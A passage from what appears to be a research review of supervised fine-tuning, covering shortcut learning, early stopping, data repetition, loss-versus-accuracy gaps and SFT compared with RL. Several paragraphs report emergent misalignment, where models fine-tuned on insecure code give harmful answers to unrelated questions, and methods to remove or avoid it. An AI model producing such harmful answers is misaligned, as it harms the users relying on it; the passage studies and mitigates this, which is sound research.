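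*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) instead trains a classifier on several datasets, then retrains it leaving out one dataset at a time. If a feature's weight shrinks sharply or changes sign when one dataset is missing, the feature was probably a shortcut specific to that dataset. A similar test for interactions would fine-tune the second model on emotion comments from a different website, which would make the generalizability ratio much more informative.

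### Shortcuts in SFT experiments

Language models can learn planted shortcuts during SFT. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate reviews from 0 to 4, using training data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4. The model then did worse on test reviews in which ambiance went with lower ratings. Training with an instruction to rely on the shortcut, then testing without the instruction, recovered most of the lost accuracy. One plausible reason is that the instruction let the model fit the data without changing its general behaviour.

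Fine-tuning can teach a model to favor one answer option with little change in its accuracy. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) made option C correct in 75% of its multiple-choice training questions. Validation accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for the original model. The paper trained the model to reason through internal states instead of words, so the numbers may differ for plain SFT.

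Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted misleading patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The higher share often lowered accuracy, but some SFT models got better at math when most training answers were between 1 and 5.

The experimental design may partly explain this result. In several of the tasks, correct answers contained a particular word and incorrect ones didn't. SFT trains only on the correct answers, so the training data lacks that contrast and the model may just learn to include the word. Including it changes the style of an answer and doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

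*Belief-Sim* (2026) measured reliance on shortcut cues by removing the cue and calculating the share of predictions that changed. The share was close to zero for most models. It reached 11% for one fully fine-tuned Qwen model, but was zero when researchers trained only that model's output layer. These results show that SFT doesn't always produce much reliance on shortcuts, even when it can update all of a model's weights.

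A model can also learn an unwanted trait that accompanies the task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the same code came with an educational explanation, the effect didn't appear.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that a trait spuriously correlated with the task produces especially large updates, because the pretrained model assigns a low probability to the two appearing together. They fine-tuned a model once, found the strongest component of the LoRA update to each weight matrix, and then restarted fine-tuning from the original model while blocking updates along those components. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the measured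 misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

The harmful part of a fine-tuning update can be its strongest part, whereas in LASER, removing the weakest components helped. However, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took the components from the end of training, so their experiment doesn't show when the model learned the unwanted trait.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment could test the four explanations together by planting two shortcuts, one before the main fine-tuning and one during it.

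1. Train a chat model on comments with random emotion labels, except that every comment containing "delivery" has the label "annoyance". This teaches the format and an old shortcut at the same time.
2. Fine-tune it on real labels, with a new shortcut that links "weekend" to "joy". In one version of the data, some "delivery" comments contradict the old shortcut. In another, no comment contains the word.
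3. Save the model after 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on, up to about 1,000.
4. At each point, measure the use of both shortcuts, accuracy on comments that contain neither word, and how well a probe can read the emotion from the model's internal states. Extract the interactions too.

If format learning causes most early gains, they should largely disappear here, because the model already knows the format. If denoising matters most, accuracy should rise as the old shortcut fades. If the shortcut fades even without counterexamples, that would be especially strong evidence that SFT removes unreliable patterns in general. If simplicity bias dominates, the model should start using the new shortcut before it gets better at comments with neither shortcut word. If accuracy on those comments rises while the model's use of both shortcuts stays the same, that would suggest stronger task features. If the loss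 falls but the predicted labels don't change, that would suggest rescaling.

The probe is needed because a model can rely more on a shortcut without losing the real feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) separates these two effects in image models, where earlier layers mostly encoded the shortcut and later layers mostly forgot the real features.

Wang and colleagues' training method is another way to fix the format. They first trained a short sequence of artificial prompt vectors with the model frozen, then fine-tuned the model with those vectors attached. The model did about as well on the task as after ordinary fine-tuning but lost much less of its ability on other tasks. Random labels are safer for this experiment because the prompt vectors may also encode something about the task.

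*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) tracked a planted shortcut through training in a small artificial setting. Models learned arithmetic problems, some of which contained a number that let them skip a step. In those problems, the models relied increasingly on this shortcut as training went on. However, they didn't start with the knowledge of a pretrained chat model, so the result can't show what SFT would do first.

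In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models from four families for 40 steps to write insecure code, saved them every few steps, and measured both coding skill and emergent misalignment. The models had usually learned nearly all of the skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, typically between steps 8 and 24. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping at that checkpoint avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

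Simplicity bias might lead us to expect the reverse order, and this one fits poorly with Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' idea that the unwanted trait produces the largest updates. But the trait could have been growing from the start without yet affecting answers to unrelated questions. The researchers also counted a checkpoint as safe if they found no statistically significant decline in alignment, so they could have missed a small one. And because they didn't teach the format first, some of the early progress in writing insecure code may have come from learning what kind of answer to give.

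## Whether longer fine-tuning still helps

Early stopping worked well in most of the insecure-code runs. Zhang and colleagues recommend it much more generally and doubt that large SFT datasets add much. But "longer" training can mean several things:

$$\text{steps}=\frac{\text{distinct examples}\times\text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

A run can have more steps because it uses more examples, repeats the same ones, or uses smaller batches. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on 20,480 worked solutions to math problems, which took 640 steps at 256 examples per step. That is fewer steps than Zhang and colleagues' useful first stage, but the run processed about two and a half times as many examples, counting repeats. So developers can't carry the 1,000-step limit over to their own runs.

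In this study, models kept improving over most of the fine-tuning run. Its co-authors include Quanshi Zhang, who led the denoising study.

### When the loss rises but the answers improve

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the SFT models overfitted after one epoch, judging by validation loss (the loss on held-out examples). Training for more epochs still raised both human preference ratings and the scores from a model trained to predict those preferences.

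Loss and accuracy can move apart because the loss penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Suppose we test an emotion model on ten comments, once after two epochs and again after eight:

| | After two epochs | After eight epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Comments labelled correctly | 6, each with probability 0.6 | 8, each with probability 0.95 |
| Comments labelled wrongly | 4, with 0.3 on the right label | 2, with 0.001 on the right label |
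| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Average loss | 0.79 | 1.42 |

Two confidently wrong answers account for 97% of the later loss. The later model is better for someone who only needs labels, but it may well be worse for someone who relies on its probabilities.

The loss on a long answer measures how well the model predicts one particular written solution, so a model that solves the problem correctly in a different way can still have a high loss.

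In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on four tasks from customers of the company Baseten, using 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the scores an AI judge gave the models' answers held steady or rose through eight epochs.

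Zhang and colleagues' observation of early overfitting is believable because their first stage on GoEmotions lasted about 1.5 epochs, close to where O'Neill and colleagues' loss changed direction. But a growing gap between training and test loss doesn't show that the model's answers are getting worse.

The judges' scores also have a weakness. The training examples were revised until they passed the same judge, so a high score partly reflects how well the model imitates its training data.

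Validation loss is still useful for choosing settings such as learning rate and batch size, but it seems to be a much poorer guide to the number of epochs. O'Neill and colleagues compared 224 one-epoch runs that varied those two settings. Among runs with the same model, task and tuning method, those with lower loss usually produced answers that were judged better.

### Repeating a small set of examples

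The strongest evidence for long training comes from models that learn to write out long chains of reasoning. Developers often train these models by repeating small datasets. LIMO used 15 epochs on a curated set of reasoning examples, and s1 used five, but neither number came from a controlled comparison.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained every run for 51,200 steps, with one example per step, and varied the number of distinct examples. The table shows average accuracy on two years of the AIME math competition and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

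| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Repetition more than doubled the accuracy of all three models. The learning rate was the one that worked best for the single-epoch run, so the comparison didn't favour repetition. In Olmo 3, validation loss rose substantially while accuracy improved. The gains stopped around when the models could predict nearly every token of their training examples, and the Qwen models then got worse.

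Much of the improvement from repetition could come from the model learning to finish its answers. After one epoch, Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer can't be correct. If those rates apply to the models in the table, about 72% of the finished answers were correct after one epoch and 44% after 32. This drop doesn't mean the model's reasoning got worse, because the few questions it finished after one epoch were probably easier.

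Kopiczko and colleagues also trained Olmo 3 on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The model did about as well as when it was trained on correct solutions, and it did better on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4% after 16 epochs). It can hardly have learned correct answers from these examples. They suggest that repetition draws out abilities the model already has, which fits the elicitation view. If so, elicitation can take many passes through the data, so slow improvement is not in itself evidence of new structure.

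Ren and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base, with 640 steps in every run:

| Distinct examples | Batch size | Epochs | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 45.4% |
| 2,560 | 32 | 8 | 61.7% | 59.9% | 51.7% |
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% |

The middle two runs differ only in repetition, and eight passes through a small set clearly beat one pass through a large set. The last run did even better. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its more varied data, but it also processed eight times as many examples in total, and larger batches make updates less erratic.

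All the training examples were about math, but the models also improved at science and coding. Scores on several subjects other than math first fell, then rose above the original model's. During the dip, the models wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas. Stopping training at that point would have made SFT look harmful. Zhang and colleagues' account of a helpful early stage followed by a harmful one doesn't fit these runs, although they started from pretrained models, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse.

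Ren and colleagues eventually found overfitting when they trained more aggressively. Sixteen epochs with a falling learning rate were mostly harmless. With a constant learning rate, some scores outside math dropped late in training, and doubling that rate made even math scores worse.

### Adding new examples

O'Neill and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about repetition. When they replaced two or more passes through 5,000 examples with half as many passes through 10,000, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. They advise adding fresh examples and limiting training to about two epochs.

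The two results are compatible, because repetition also raised validation loss in Kopiczko and colleagues' runs. The disagreement is about whether the higher loss matters. In this follow-up, O'Neill and colleagues scored answers to only 50 questions per model. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error would be about 6.5 percentage points, so the scores can't show whether fresh examples also produced better answers.

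Training on more distinct examples lowers the loss, which counts against the idea that SFT learns almost nothing after a short start. In one-epoch runs, going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut validation loss by about 20% on one customer task and 8% on another, with similar reductions for Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 15,000-example runs also had three times as many steps, so these results don't separate the effect of more varied examples from that of more steps. They do show that the extra training carried over to new examples from the same task.

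The point where the loss starts rising also depends on the data. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the loss was still falling at the end of three epochs, although 96% of the 8-billion-parameter model's measured improvement came in the first two.

Whether new examples help also depends on which model generated them. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo 3 for 16 epochs on solutions from each of two teacher models. Increasing the examples from 400 to 1,600 raised average accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5% with the stronger teacher but left it at about 21% with the weaker one.

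Ren and colleagues found an even larger effect of content. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,000 short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered its coding score from 37.5% to 20.4% and did not improve its math. Training it on 20,000 worked solutions to a simple number game raised its AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%. The game involves hardly any mathematical knowledge, but its solutions show how to try something, check it and go back.

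Fine-tuning datasets for general-purpose assistants have tended to grow. Lambert recalls that datasets of about 10,000 human-written examples were among the best soon after ChatGPT appeared. Large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks, and Lambert suggests about a million prompts for a model that will be trained further. A million varied prompts can cover many tasks, so that figure is a poor guide to how many emotion labels one classifier needs.

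### What the extra passes cost

A model may lose other abilities even while it keeps improving at its task. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, Qwen3-8B followed 73% of a set of general instructions after two epochs on a customer-support task and 34% after eight. On tasks where the model scored low to begin with, extra epochs made little difference.

By contrast, Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating 200 examples damaged general knowledge less than training once on a larger set for the same number of steps. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to follow unusual instructions. The starting models probably differed too. O'Neill and colleagues' Qwen3-8B followed 78% of the instructions before training, while Ren and colleagues measured about 55% for a version that had only been pretrained, even with more lenient scoring. O'Neill and colleagues'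 model had apparently already learned to follow instructions, so it had more of that ability to lose.

Part of this drop in instruction-following comes from the learning rate. In a single eight-epoch run on the support task, keeping the rate constant gave about the same validation loss as lowering it gradually, but instruction-following ended at 15% instead of 39%.

Long SFT can also make a model harder to improve afterwards. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that more epochs kept raising scores after SFT but reduced the gains from later reinforcement learning. Rising validation loss predicted these smaller gains well, so it can be a useful warning even while accuracy is improving. *SignalReasoner* (2026) addresses the same concern by starting its later training from an intermediate version of the model. Validation loss in its SFT run fell from 1.01 to 0.684 and then rose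 to about 0.71.

### Compared with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made the best-known argument that RL teaches a model rules, while SFT makes it memorize examples. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task, then changed one rule in each. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 and now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, directions such as "north" became ones such as "left". The prompts stated the new rules.

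| Test under the new rule, text version | Starting point | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, games solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced the failure to the model ignoring changed instructions. They used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In one Sokoban test, the prompt told the model to answer with numbers instead of "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the scoring program still accepted only the old words. The SFT model scored almost as well as on the original puzzle, which showed that it could still solve Sokoban but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

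The model had learned to ignore the instructions because they were identical in every training example. More examples of the same kind wouldn't fix this shortcut. When Lin and colleagues gave the moves new random names in each example, the models learned to read the instructions. For harder puzzles, the models also needed worked reasoning in the training examples. That reasoning came from a model trained with RL, so the success isn't entirely due to SFT.

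These runs match Zhang and colleagues' account most closely. Accuracy under reworded instructions typically rose briefly, then collapsed to near zero as SFT continued. Early stopping would have limited the collapse, but varying the instructions largely prevented it.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported results less favourable to SFT in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, which tested Qwen3 models separately on calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and spotting errors. RL kept the five skills fairly balanced, while SFT often improved one or two and pushed others, such as simulation, below the original model's level. The length of the SFT runs matters when interpreting this result, because Ren and colleagues also found narrow gains after one epoch of training on math, but much broader gains after eight.

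Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four subjects, either mixed together or one after another:

| Training | Math | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| SFT, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT, one after another | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| RL, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
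| RL, one after another | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

The average decline of 23.1% reported for the third row is an average of relative changes, and the collapse in logic accounts for most of it. Without logic, the decline is about 7%. Mixing the same subjects during training turned the losses into small gains, so the order of the data was the main problem.

Part of their explanation comes from how RL computes its updates. For each prompt, the model writes $G$ answers, and the update is

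$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G}A_k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x),\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{G}A_k=0$$

where $A_k$ is answer $k$'s reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, the values of $A_k$ are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Anything that raises the probability of all four answers equally, such as a shared format, cancels out. SFT has no such cancellation, so it also pushes the model toward whatever style the examples share.

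The SFT updates were about 250 times as large as the RL updates, which could explain much of the interference on its own. Comparing runs that changed the model by the same amount would help test this. It is also unclear how general the difference is. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT noticeably changed 93% of the weights and RL about 20%, but Bai and colleagues report that the two methods changed similar proportions.

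Other comparisons of SFT and RL are mixed. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) reports that RL-trained models interfere less when merged. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) found that SFT did better on problems like those in training, while RL did better on problems adapted from human sources. Ren and colleagues gave both methods the same questions and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. However, their SFT model learned from a larger model's solutions, while their RL model learned only from rewards.

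### Training on fewer tokens

Developers can keep the same examples but leave some tokens in each answer out of the loss. The effect depends on which tokens they drop, because a token that the model already predicts with 99% probability gets only about a hundredth of the push that one with a probability near zero gets. After one epoch, Olmo 3's top prediction matched about three quarters of its training tokens. Dropping the most predictable tokens should change little, unless a long answer contains so many that their small pushes add up.

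Dropping surprising tokens can change much more. Some are typos or wrong labels, which the model is better off not learning. A good filter has to remove these and keep the tokens that teach the model something it lacks, as with the Yoruba and Zulu text, where training that played down unlikely tokens did worse.

### Interactions as a stopping signal

Zhang and colleagues propose using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. But they also report that the late patterns appear as the gap between training and test loss widens. If so, a developer could just watch that gap, which takes far less computation.

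At 40 seconds per input, the middle of the reported range, extracting the interactions for 200 prompts takes over two hours for every saved version of the model. Each ten-word prompt requires 1,024 runs of the model, so the same computation would measure an ordinary loss on about 200,000 prompts, several times as many as GoEmotions contains. Measuring whether the patterns generalise also requires fine-tuning a second model.

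A general rise in the model's confidence may also be enough to change the signal, because it can push weak old patterns over a fixed salience threshold.

Measuring interactions takes extra work, which is justified only if it reveals something that the loss misses. Zhang and colleagues did not compare using interactions to decide when to stop training with using validation loss or task accuracy. A useful test would be to save a model after one, two, four and eight epochs, choose a version using each method, and compare the chosen versions on reworded instructions and on comments from another website. Validation loss can miss failures on such data, so this is where measuring interactions is most likely to be worthwhile.
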